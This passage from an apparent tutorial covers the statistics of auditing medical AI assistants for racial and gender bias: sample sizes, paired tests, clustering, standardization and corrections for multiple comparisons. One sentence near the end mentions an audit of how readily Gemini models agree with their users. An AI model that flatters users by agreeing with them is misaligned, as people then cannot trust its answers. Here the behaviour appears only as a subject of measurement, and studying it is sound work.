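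Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In an invented example with true-or-false questions, setting it to zero removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same, and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. If the model answers a multiple-choice question in a single token without written reasoning, a better method is to use the probability it gives to the right option, which is equivalent to averaging unlimited runs of the prompt. This works only if the provider reveals those probabilities.

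### Rewordings and patients who return

Rewording a story doesn't produce a fully independent case either. Qiu measured this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) using GSM-Symbolic, a test that generates many variants of a school mathematics problem from each template. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each.

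Survey statisticians describe this loss with the design effect. With V variants per source, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how similar the results from one source are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In Qiu's pilot, ρ was estimated at 0.74, so using ten variants per template multiplies the variance by 7.7, and the 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. The measured loss was larger than this because the comparison sample included nearly half of a small pool of templates, which made it vary unusually little.

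In a label-swap test, the auditor needs ρ for the gap between the two patients' results, not for accuracy. Rewordings of a hard story are all hard, but subtracting one patient's result from the other's cancels this shared difficulty. The loss may therefore be smaller than in mathematics. If ρ for the gap were 0.2, 50 stories with five rewordings each would be equivalent to about 140 independent cases, not 250. Qiu recommends estimating ρ from a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources, since smaller pilots gave much less reliable predictions.

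One of Miller's examples is MGSM, which has 2,500 questions made from 250 problems, each written in several languages. Accounting for this grouping made the standard errors 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, they were 3.05 times as large. Such corrections need a reasonable number of groups. In Qiu's test with 10 templates, 95% intervals made by resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time.

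The six-case part of the pain audit by Young and Matthews shows how much the choice of unit of analysis matters. When they counted every pair of answers, the minimum detectable difference in opioid recommendations was between 4 and 14 points wherever the answers varied. When they treated the case as the unit, the 95% intervals reached as far as −25 and +20 points. Only the case-level analysis can support conclusions about other patients in pain, because the pair-level figure describes just those six cases.

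Six cases are also too few for the test they used. The test assigns plus and minus signs to the case averages in every possible combination, and the p-value is the share of combinations whose overall difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Six cases have only 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the observed combination and the one with every sign reversed always count, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. None of the seven comparisons with the White man could therefore have stayed significant after correction for testing seven groups, however biased the model was. Young and Matthews acknowledge this and rely on their 50 Q-Pain cases for such conclusions.

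Real records have the same problem when patients return. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes a comparison of how well a model identified diabetes patients in two racial groups who were later readmitted. The groups had 43 and 31 readmissions, from 38 and 24 patients. A hospital can avoid the problem by choosing one visit per patient at random.

### A tolerated gap and unequal groups

So far the audit has asked whether there is any gap at all. Singh and colleagues, whose tutorial covers audits of separate groups, test whether the gap exceeds a tolerated amount. An auditor might set this amount from the unfairness of current care. Their formula gives the total sample:

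total n = 7.84 × [σ₁²/w + σ₂²/(1 − w)] / (d − tolerated gap)²

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances in the two groups, and w is the first group's share of the sample. For accuracy, each group's variance is p(1 − p), using that group's own p. With groups of equal size, equal variances and a tolerance of zero, this becomes the earlier formula.

An audit needs more patients if the hospital is willing to tolerate a small gap. If the hospital tolerates 2 points and expects a gap of 5, the audit has to detect the remaining 3 points, which takes about 2,800 patients per group instead of 1,000. A significant result is then evidence that the gap is larger than 2 points, not just that there is a gap. Showing that the assistant is fair would still require an equivalence test, which has its own sample-size calculation.

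The tutorial uses the two-sided cut-off of 1.96, although it tests for a gap in only one direction. This holds the false-alarm rate to about 2.5%. A one-sided test at the full 5% would need about a fifth fewer patients, but it could not detect an assistant that was worse for the group the auditor assumed it served better.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed sample, the Neyman allocation, which makes each group's share proportional to its standard deviation, σ. If the assistant is right for 90% of White patients and 80% of Black patients, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4, so 57% of the sample should be Black. This saves only about 2% of the patients compared with an equal split. The hospital would also have to guess the two accuracies beforehand, and *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that an allocation based on a small pilot can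 be less efficient than an equal split. An equal split is therefore a good default when comparing accuracy.

Sampling patients at random makes differences much harder to detect than sampling equal numbers from each group. If 10% of the hospital's patients are Black, a random sample of 2,000 records contains about 200 Black patients, and the minimum detectable difference is 8.3 points. With 1,000 records from each group, it is 5.0 points.

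Sometimes no more cases are available from the smaller group. Suppose the hospital has only 300 Black patients with confirmed diagnoses. Comparing them with 300 White patients gives a minimum detectable difference of 9.1 points. Using 1,200 White patients lowers it to 7.2 points, but adding more can never lower it below 6.5.

### What raises the number

The choice of outcome can affect the number of cases needed as much as the size of the gap does. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a program predicts whether people have a high income. Detecting a 9-point racial difference in how often it predicts a high income requires 855 people, but detecting an 11-point difference in how often it recognizes people who do have high incomes requires 1,379, because only those people count toward the second rate.

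The effect is much stronger for a rare disease. If the hospital wants to know whether the assistant misses heart attacks more often in one group, only patients with heart attacks count. If the assistant catches 80% of heart attacks, the hospital needs about 1,000 patients with heart attacks per group to detect a 5-point gap. If one patient in ten in the sample has had a heart attack, that requires about 10,000 patients per group. A label-swap test avoids this tenfold increase because the hospital can write every case about a heart attack.

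Rare errors are hard to study even when every patient is counted. If a serious error occurs in 2% of one group and 4% of the other, detecting the difference takes about 1,140 patients per group. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, it takes about 4,700 per group. The risk doubles in both examples, but in the second there would be only about 23 errors in one group and 47 in the other, even with that many patients.

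Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, ran audits on invented patients for 16 medical prediction tasks and calculated a minimum detectable difference for each patient characteristic. Error rates differed between age groups by 11 points on average, but the difference was not significant in any task. The smallest age group contained about 30 patients with the condition, so the minimum detectable difference for age was 33 points. The smallest combined group, Black patients without insurance, had 30 patients in total, including those without the condition. These thresholds are rough, because some characteristics showed significant differences in all 16 tasks despite gaps below their thresholds. Reporting them is still far more informative than reporting only that there was no significant difference by age.

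Testing combinations of race and gender requires a larger sample. If the hospital wants to compare Black women with White women and Black men with White men, it needs about 1,000 patients in each of the four groups, or 4,000 in total. It may also want to know whether the racial gap is larger for women than for men. The estimate of that difference includes the sampling error of all four groups. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two gaps therefore takes about 2,000 patients per group, or 8,000 in total, four times as many as the simple racial comparison.

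Testing several groups also requires a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. If the hospital makes seven comparisons and divides the 5% level equally among them, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.69, and each comparison needs about 60% more cases.

### Finding power by simulation

The formulas assume that averages follow a bell-shaped curve, which is a good approximation for 1,000 patients. Bowyer and colleagues tested the approximation on small samples of simulated data with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger with fewer questions, and it also appeared in paired and grouped designs. They argue against using the approximation below a few hundred questions, whereas Miller recommends it for any test with many questions. The hospital's label-swap test is borderline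 because it has 250 cases, but at 8% discordant only about 20 of them carry information about the gap.

Simulation avoids the approximation. The auditor invents a world in which the bias is known, runs the planned audit in it thousands of times, and counts how often the audit finds the bias. For the hospital's test with one run per version, a short program can do it:

1. Set the true probabilities. For a 5-point gap with 8% discordant pairs, only the White version is right in 6.5% of cases and only the Black version in 1.5%.
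2. Draw 250 cases at random with these probabilities.
3. Apply exactly the test planned for the real data and record whether the result is significant.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten thousand times. The share of significant results is the power, accurate to about one percentage point.
5. Change both probabilities to 4%, so that there is no gap, and repeat. The share of significant results is now the false-alarm rate, which should be no more than 5%.

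The exact version of McNemar's test, which is suitable for so few discordant pairs, has about 78% power and a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Because the test is a little stricter than the formula assumes, it needs about 265 cases to reach 80% power. The formula was nearly right here, but it could be far off with 30 cases or a very rare error.

The same approach can handle designs that have no simple formula. For repeated runs, the program first draws each case's probability of a right answer and the effect of changing the patient's race in that case, which has a mean of d and a spread of t across cases. It then draws m answers for each version. For rewordings, it adds a shared component to all versions of the same story. Bowyer and colleagues generate paired answers by drawing two correlated random numbers for each question and marking an answer right if its number exceeds a threshold. A higher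 correlation produces fewer discordant pairs, so the auditor can adjust it until the simulated share of discordant pairs matches the share in the pilot.

The free Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) does some of this work. It calculates power from a formula or by simulation and can resample whole groups of related answers. The simulation has a setting for the fraction of questions on which the two sets of answers are linked. Chandrahas calls this a simplification and advises treating the result as indicative. The library compares two models, but an auditor could instead enter the answers for two patients.

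With ten runs per version, the hospital could detect a gap of 4.9 points using its 100 cases, provided the pilot confirms the values of t and s². If its clinicians decide that a 3-point gap would matter, it needs 7.84 × 0.03 / 0.03², or about 260 cases. Generating the 5,200 answers would cost little, and the main expense would be having two clinicians check the 160 additional cases.

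## Comparing accuracy across real groups of patients

Real groups of patients can differ in how an illness appears, how they describe it and how doctors record it. A label-swap test leaves out these differences.

Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, are an example. Roy and colleagues cite a study in which the clips read 92% or more despite dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. If a model treats a reading of 93% as safe whether the case describes the patient as Black or White, it passes the label-swap test. On real records, the same answer would be wrong more often for Black patients.

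Accuracy can also depend on the words patients use. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested a program that predicted depression from Facebook posts. According to Penn Medicine, it did well for White users but was more than three times less predictive for Black users. Training a model on posts by Black users did not fix this. Rai suggested that the model may need more data, or that stigma may keep Black users from showing signs of depression online.

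Doctors' notes also vary with the patient's gender. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, an analysis of 1.8 million critical care records, found that doctors wrote more about emotion, both positive and negative, when the patient was a woman, even after accounting for the diagnosis and each doctor's writing style. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* swapped the gender in 50 real cardiac notes, but swapped notes still have the wording that doctors chose for the original patient.

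### When the groups have different illnesses

Comparing real patients brings in all these differences, along with differences in age, severity and disease mix.

Suppose the hospital samples 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients, all with either pneumonia or sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is easy to mistake for something else. These numbers are invented.

| Disease | White patients diagnosed correctly | Black patients diagnosed correctly |
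|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 765 of 850 (90%) | 585 of 650 (90%) |
| Sarcoidosis | 75 of 150 (50%) | 175 of 350 (50%) |
| Both | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |

The assistant is equally accurate for both groups within each disease, but its overall accuracy differs between them by 8 points. This gap is more than four standard errors from zero, so chance does not explain it. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the same gap.

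Stratifying means comparing the groups separately within each disease, as the first two rows do. Standardizing combines those rows into one number per group, using the same disease mix for both:

standardized accuracy = sum over diseases of (share of the disease in the common mix) × (the group's accuracy on that disease)

In the two groups together, 75% of patients have pneumonia and 25% have sarcoidosis. The standardized accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% for both groups, so the gap disappears.

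Standardizing can also reveal a gap. Suppose the two groups' disease mixes were swapped, and the assistant was right for 82% of Black patients with pneumonia and 42% of those with sarcoidosis. Its overall accuracy would be 76% for both groups, even though it did 8 points worse for Black patients on each disease.

Comparing patients within a single disease makes the estimate of the gap less precise. With only 150 White and 350 Black sarcoidosis patients, the 95% interval for the gap extends almost 10 points either way. A real hospital treats hundreds of diseases, so it would have to group them, for example by organ system and how hard they are to diagnose.

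*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually be more accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose, for example, that a model is given only the sex of each Berlin patient with papilledema and must predict whether the cause is idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH). It will be most accurate if it predicts IIH for every woman and for no man, which is correct for 75% of the women and 59% of the men. It will then detect every case of IIH among the women and none among the men.

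Balancing the disease mix would not remove that difference, because the model uses the patient's sex. Pfohl and colleagues find that a difference in disease mix fully explains a gap only if each disease looks the same in both groups and the model does not use group membership. They call a difference in how often groups have a disease "label shift" and a difference in how the disease appears "presentation shift". If a gap remains after the hospital balances the diseases, possible causes include presentation shift and the model's response to race.

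### When to leave the gap in

In the example with two lung diseases, the assistant makes 80 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 Black patients than per 1,000 White patients. Standardizing explains those extra errors, but the patients are still misdiagnosed. Anyone deciding whether a hospital should use the assistant, or what its maker should fix first, also needs to know the gap before standardizing.

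A disease can be hard for a model to diagnose because researchers have neglected it. The assistant may do badly on sarcoidosis because its training data contained few examples, perhaps since the disease mostly affected patients whom researchers studied less. Pfohl and colleagues warn that reweighting cannot show whether a model is poorly fitted in this way or does as well as the evidence allows.

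An auditor should be most careful about adjusting for things that unequal care may have caused. If doctors ask Black patients fewer questions, their notes will be shorter and the assistant will have less information. Comparing only notes of equal length would hide the problem the audit was meant to find. Adjusting for severity has the same drawback if one group arrives sicker because doctors sent its members home the first time. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) attributes a gap between insurance groups to the complexity of their patients, "rather than algorithmic bias". Even if that is correct, patients with one kind of insurance still get less reliable predictions. The hospital should publish both the raw and the adjusted gap, and list what it adjusted for.

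### Sensitivity and the rate of positive predictions

For a single disease, overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most, so audits of real patients often use other measures. Y = 1 means the patient has the disease, and Ŷ = 1 means the model's output includes it.

sensitivity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

positive-prediction gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group B)

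Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model correctly diagnoses. Equal opportunity requires sensitivity to be the same in both groups. Demographic parity requires the model to diagnose the disease equally often in both groups, whether or not the diagnoses are correct.

Demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, is a poor goal for diagnosis. If 10% of the men and 5% of the women in a sample are having a heart attack, a perfect model has a positive-prediction gap of 5 points and a sensitivity gap of zero. A model that diagnosed heart attacks in a random 8% of patients would satisfy demographic parity. Still, a large positive-prediction gap is worth investigating when the disease is about equally common in both groups.

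Sensitivity doesn't count false positives, so equalized odds is a stricter requirement. It requires groups to have equal sensitivity and equal false-positive rates, where the false-positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom the model diagnoses with it. Studies of chest X-rays often use the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with disease whom the model labels healthy. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) compares this rate in each group with the rate in the largest group. It estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling patients, keeping all of each person's data together.

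### When the recorded diagnosis is wrong

All these measures except the positive-prediction gap depend on a reference diagnosis, and doctors may have missed the disease more often in one group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women in the hospital's sample have heart disease, but doctors recorded it for 90 of the men and only 60 of the women. The table compares two possible assistants.

| Assistant | Measured sensitivity, men | Measured sensitivity, women | True sensitivity, men | True sensitivity, women |
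|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes 80% of cases, recorded or not | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Repeats the doctors' diagnoses | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% |

The assistant that copies the doctors' mistakes gets a perfect score for fairness and accuracy. The fair assistant gets a lower score, and the audit also counts a false alarm for each patient whom this assistant diagnosed correctly but the doctors missed. There are 32 such women and 8 such men, so the fair assistant appears to raise more false alarms for women.

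Patients with a recorded diagnosis may also differ from others with the same condition. *Gender and multilingual bias in observations of children* found that treatment plans for girls with developmental language disorder used phrases such as "very seriously delayed" more often than plans for boys, possibly because the girls in the data had a more severe form. If girls get a diagnosis only when their problems are obvious, a model tested on diagnosed children will seem better at recognizing the disorder in girls than it is.

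Sometimes the reference measures the wrong thing. Roy and colleagues describe a widely used program that used the cost of past care as a measure of need. Less money had gone to Black patients' care, so the program gave them lower risk scores than equally ill White patients.

The hospital can check its reference diagnoses by having clinicians review a random sample of records from each group, including patients with no recorded disease. The clinicians should not see the assistant's answer or the patient's race. Later events can also reveal errors, such as a heart attack a week after a diagnosis of anxiety. Neither method can show what a test would have found if nobody ordered it.

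### When race is missing or wrong

Some studies lack the data to make these comparisons. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto did not collect race or ethnicity, so *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care* could check its models only by age and sex. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* could not compare groups because the data's controllers, citing privacy, did not let the researchers link documents to patients.

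Where records do include race, they can be wrong. If a share a of the patients recorded as Black are really White, and a share b of those recorded as White are really Black, the audit will on average find:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

If 10% of each group is misrecorded, a true gap of 5 points looks like 4, assuming the recording errors are unrelated to the assistant's accuracy.

Missing race entries can bias the result in either direction. If staff often don't record the race of patients who arrive unconscious, dropping the incomplete records removes many of the sickest people, and perhaps more from one group than another. The hospital should report the assistant's accuracy for patients of unknown race as a separate row.

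### Language models on real interviews and notes

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) used interviews rather than routine records. In these interviews, 555 people talked about stressful experiences. Five language models read each transcript and answered yes or no for anxiety disorder, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and any current disorder. Trained clinicians had separately given each person a structured diagnostic interview, which supplied the reference diagnosis.

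All five models were more accurate about depression in men than in women. GPT-4.1 Mini was right for 91% of men and 82% of women, and LLaMA 3 was right for 89% of men and 72% of women. The sample had 276 men and 278 women, so the 95% interval for GPT-4.1 Mini's 9-point gap runs from about 3 to 15 points.

Higher accuracy for men does not establish that the models recognize depression better in men, because accuracy also depends on how common depression is in each group. Only 81 of the 555 people had depression. If 28 of them were men and 53 were women, a program that always answered "no" would be right for 90% of men and 81% of women, almost exactly GPT-4.1 Mini's results. With that split, the difference in how common depression is could account for at most 9 points of LLaMA 3's 17-point gap. Comparing sensitivity and the false-positive rate by sex would help distinguish a difference in recognition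 from a difference in how common depression is.

Zhu and colleagues also found that when GPT-4.1 Mini missed an anxiety disorder, its explanation mentioned coping, support or normal functioning more often than when it recognized one. If one group of patients talks more about coping, the model could have lower sensitivity for that group, and swapping the race or gender label would not reveal the gap.

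Zhu and colleagues combined all non-White participants into one group because the racial groups were so small. This can hide a problem that affects only one of those groups. GPT-5 Mini was right about anxiety for 69% of White and 56% of non-White participants, while GPT-4.1 Mini was right for 71% of both.

Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2025), in *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and LLaMA 3 on real hospital notes and psychiatric interviews. In one task, the models predicted from a note whether the patient would be alive a year later. The notes came from MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. The team chose 500 test notes so that about half the patients in each group had died, which prevents different death rates from creating a gap in accuracy between groups.

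GPT-4 was right in 77% of these cases. It predicted survival 8.2 percentage points less often for Black patients than for White patients. Among patients who survived, it was right 3.5 percentage points less often for Black patients than for White patients. Zhou and colleagues treat survival as the positive outcome, so their "equal opportunity" figure measures how well the model identifies survivors, not how well it identifies patients who died.

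The paper reports these gaps without confidence intervals. Even if half of the 500 patients had been Black and half White, each group would have had only about 125 survivors. The 95% interval for the 3.5-point gap would then extend about 10 points either way, and the 8.2-point gap would also fall just short of significance. All three models showed similar gaps, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because the models were given the same notes.

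In the interview task, the models had to decide whether a person had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or neither. LLaMA 3 had no gaps between groups because it diagnosed everyone with schizophrenia. Another study, *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, found GPT-4 to be the fairest model on data from both Vanderbilt University Medical Center and MIMIC-IV, although models trained on local data predicted better.

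### How quickly the groups shrink

*A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods* tested fairness on the notes of 299 Covid patients, of whom about 60 were Black and 12 were Hispanic. If a model is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 12 patients has a standard error of 11.5 percentage points. One of the data sets in *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* included one Asian and two Black patients, and the paper describes its comparison as exploratory.

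Large data sets have the same problem when an audit divides patients by several characteristics. KAISEN, by Roy and colleagues, audited clinical risk models rather than language models. It started with 12,000 invented patients for each disease, used most of them to build and adjust the models, and split the rest into 78 groups by race, insurance, income and other traits. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest had 30.

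Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the disease. The smallest racial group had about nine such patients on average, so the minimum detectable difference in sensitivity was 60 percentage points. When the audit grouped patients by both race and insurance, the smallest group had about three, and the minimum detectable difference was 102 points, more than the largest possible gap of 100.

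The paper's separate table of power by group size is unsafe for planning because two of its columns conflict. For 1,000 patients per group, it lists 15% power to detect a 5-point gap. It also lists a minimum detectable difference of 4.6 points, which would mean more than 80% power at 5 points. With the 30% rate that Roy and colleagues use elsewhere, the formula for independent groups gives 68% power and a minimum detectable difference of 5.7 points.

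An audit that checks race and gender separately can miss differences between combinations of the two. Suppose the assistant is right for 84% of White men and Black women but 76% of White women and Black men. If the four groups are the same size, its accuracy is 80% for each race and each gender, so the audit finds no difference. Al Noman and Hashem (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, report that such separate summaries hid differences in errors between subgroups, including larger ones, in models predicting deaths in intensive care.

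### Methods for small and overlapping groups

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) choose a test based on how much data they have. They count the positive and negative predictions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they divide the gap by its standard error, as in the hospital's first audit. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method that first treats every possible rate as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the data. If an assistant were right for all 12 patients in a group, the same approach would put its accuracy there between 75% and almost 100%.

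Some groups are too small for a test to detect differences. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model gives 90% of all patients a negative prediction, a group whose members all get negative predictions must have at least 35 people for the difference to be statistically significant. If the hospital's assistant recommends urgent care for 10% of patients, it could recommend urgent care for nobody in a group of 30, and the test would not detect a difference.

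Another method uses data from related groups to estimate accuracy for a small group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits one statistical model to all the groups together and reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. For example, results for Black men and White women can help estimate accuracy for Black women. However, the estimate may hide a problem that affects only Black women.

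An auditor who checks many groups also needs margins of error that hold for all of them together. With 58 separate 95% intervals, about three would be expected to miss the true value. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, solve this with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. For the hospital's 2,000 records, the method would work roughly like this:

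1. Draw 2,000 patients at random from the records, allowing the same patient to appear more than once.
2. Calculate how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, and how much this difference has changed from the original data. Scale the change to allow for the group's size.
3. Write down the largest scaled change in any group.
4. Repeat these steps many times, and find the value that 95% of the largest changes stay below.
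5. Convert that value back into a margin for each group, which will be wider for smaller groups.

In large samples, there is a 95% chance that the bounds for all groups are correct. The method also accounts for overlap between groups, because a Black woman drawn twice counts twice among Black patients, among women and among Black women.

Cherian and Candès distinguish between certifying that a model performs adequately for a group and flagging a group for a likely problem. They consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they use a looser standard for flags. In an audit of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, they examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age among 6,781 people. They flagged groups whose false-positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average, using a method designed to keep the expected share of flags that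 are wrong to 10%.

The hospital could use the same method to certify that the assistant's accuracy for each group is no more than 5 points below its overall accuracy. A group of 30 patients would have too wide a margin of error to pass, even if the assistant diagnosed them as accurately as everyone else, so the hospital would need more records to certify that group.

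## Analysing many comparisons without false alarms

Once the hospital has its answers, it needs a significance test for each comparison. The false-alarm rate stays at 5% only if the test suits how the hospital collected the answers. Even then, dozens of tests will usually produce a few false alarms.

### Paired answers

Suppose the hospital runs the White and Black versions of 1,000 cases once each and gets these invented results.

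| | Black version right | Black version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| White version right | 760 | 50 |
| White version wrong | 30 | 160 |

The assistant is right for 81% of the White versions and 79% of the Black ones. McNemar's test uses only the 80 discordant pairs, because the other 920 cases favor neither version. If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b pairs in one direction and c in the other, the test calculates:

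z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here z is 20/√80, or 2.24, and the p-value is 0.025. If the hospital ignored the pairing and treated the answers as coming from two separate groups of 1,000 patients, the standard error of the gap would double from 0.9 to 1.8 points. The p-value would then be 0.26, and the hospital would find no significant difference.

The formula is an approximation. The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities of the observed split and of every more uneven one. The mid-p version does the same but gives the observed split half weight. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test was too cautious, with an average false-alarm rate of 2%. The mid-p test's rate averaged 3.5% and never went above 5%. The simple formula's rate went above 5% in 29%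 of the scenarios, but never above 5.4%.

They recommend the mid-p version and advise against the exact version, which the hospital used in its power simulation. With 50 pairs against 30, the choice hardly matters (0.026 for mid-p, 0.033 for exact). With 14 against 5, the mid-p value is 0.041 and the exact value is 0.064, so an auditor who chooses the version after seeing the data can choose whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level.

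### Several answers to each case

McNemar's test uses one answer per version. If the hospital has ten answers per version, it can average them and calculate one gap per case. It can then test those gaps with a sign-flip or permutation test, which tries every combination of plus and minus signs, as Young and Matthews did with their six cases.

Suppose there are only seven cases, and the White version's advantage in them is 30, 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 and −10 percentage points, a total of 90. If race had no effect, each gap could as easily have had the opposite sign. Seven signs can combine in 128 ways, and 10 of those give a total at least as far from zero as 90, so the p-value is 10/128, or 0.078. With 100 cases there are too many combinations to list, so a program draws a large random sample of them. With only one run per version, every gap is 1, 0 or −1, and the sign-flip test is the same as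 the exact McNemar test.

Regression is more flexible, because one model can include race, sex and their combination. For right-or-wrong answers it usually reports an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are 81/19 for the White versions above and 79/21 for the Black ones, and dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.88. An ordinary regression would treat every answer as separate evidence. Auditors have two common ways to avoid this:

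- A mixed-effects model includes a term for how hard each case is. If the effect of race also varies from case to case, the model needs a term for that too, or it will still count repeated runs as new evidence about race.
- Generalized estimating equations (GEE) fit an ordinary regression, then work out the standard errors from how much whole cases differ from one another.

Both need a reasonable number of cases. *GYROval* (2026) gives a usual minimum of about 50 independent groups of answers, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cautions that no single cut-off separates safe from unsafe numbers.

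Ignoring the pairing made the hospital's test too weak, but counting repeated runs as new cases produces too many false alarms. Suppose race makes no difference on average, but raises the assistant's accuracy in some cases and lowers it in others, with the 10-point spread assumed in the sample-size calculation. If the hospital runs 100 cases ten times each and analyzes them as 1,000 separate pairs, about 10% of such audits will give a false alarm. With 100 runs of each case, about 41% will.

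*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models agree with their users, analyzed 8,830 answers as if they were independent, although they came from only 350 prompts. The paper estimates that they carried as much information as about 1,716 independent answers, and that its confidence intervals should have been 2.3 times as wide. Intervals that narrow would miss the true value almost 40% of the time. The main differences between model generations remained significant when the analysis used one result per prompt. Averaging related answers before testing avoids this problem at any scale. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averaged its roughly 2 billion data points by entity before running any test.

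### How false alarms add up

If each of m independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^m. That is 14% for three tests, 40% for ten and 54% for fifteen, as *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* shows. The chance is a little lower when the comparisons overlap. Comparing four racial groups with one another takes six tests, for which the formula gives 26%, but the true figure is about 20% because each group appears in three of the six.

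Suppose the hospital compares Black with White patients, and women with men, on three outcomes each. The table shows six invented p-values in order of size, with the threshold each must meet under three common corrections. An asterisk marks a result that remains significant.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0083* | 0.0083* | 0.0083* |
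| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100* | 0.0167* |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250* |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333* |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.700 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, five of the six results are significant.

The **Bonferroni** correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies that threshold to each one. One result meets the threshold, and the chance of even one false alarm in the whole set stays at or below 5%.

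**Holm** gives the same guarantee but relaxes the threshold at each step. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Two results remain significant. *Bonferroni-Holm and permutation tests to compare health data* describes Holm as uniformly more powerful than plain Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use the plain version except that it is easier to explain.

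**Benjamini-Hochberg** ranks the six p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05/6 times its rank. The largest p-value that meets its threshold is significant, and so are all the smaller ones. Here the fourth is the largest to do so, which makes four results significant, including the third, even though it misses its own threshold.

The last method, from Benjamini and Hochberg's *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995), limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. If every true difference is zero, this is as strict as limiting the chance of any false alarm. Otherwise it is more lenient. It suits a first screening, where the hospital will retest whatever it finds. Holm is safer when a single significant result would lead the hospital to reject the assistant. Holm's guarantee also holds however the tests are correlated, while Benjamini-Hochberg's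 holds for independent tests and some kinds of correlation.

Strong results can remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) used 98 sentences from hospital notes to test which words an older medical language model predicts after different patient descriptions. All 17 differences that were significant before the Benjamini-Hochberg correction remained significant after it.

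The auditor also has to decide which tests to correct together, and this choice can change the result. In the pain audit by Young and Matthews, 25 of 1,386 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05. None remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the whole study. Six remained significant after a Holm correction within sets of seven, and all six favored Black patients.

Those six results came from five of the 102 sets built on the Q-Pain cases. If the models were fair, each set would have a 5% chance of containing a false alarm, so about five sets would contain one. But all six results point the same way, which would be unusual by chance, so a small real preference remains possible.

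### Fourteen significant results in radiology

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest audits of diagnosis, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They took 330 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*, removed 44 in which the disease was much more common in one sex, and wrote eight versions of each of the other 286, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes.

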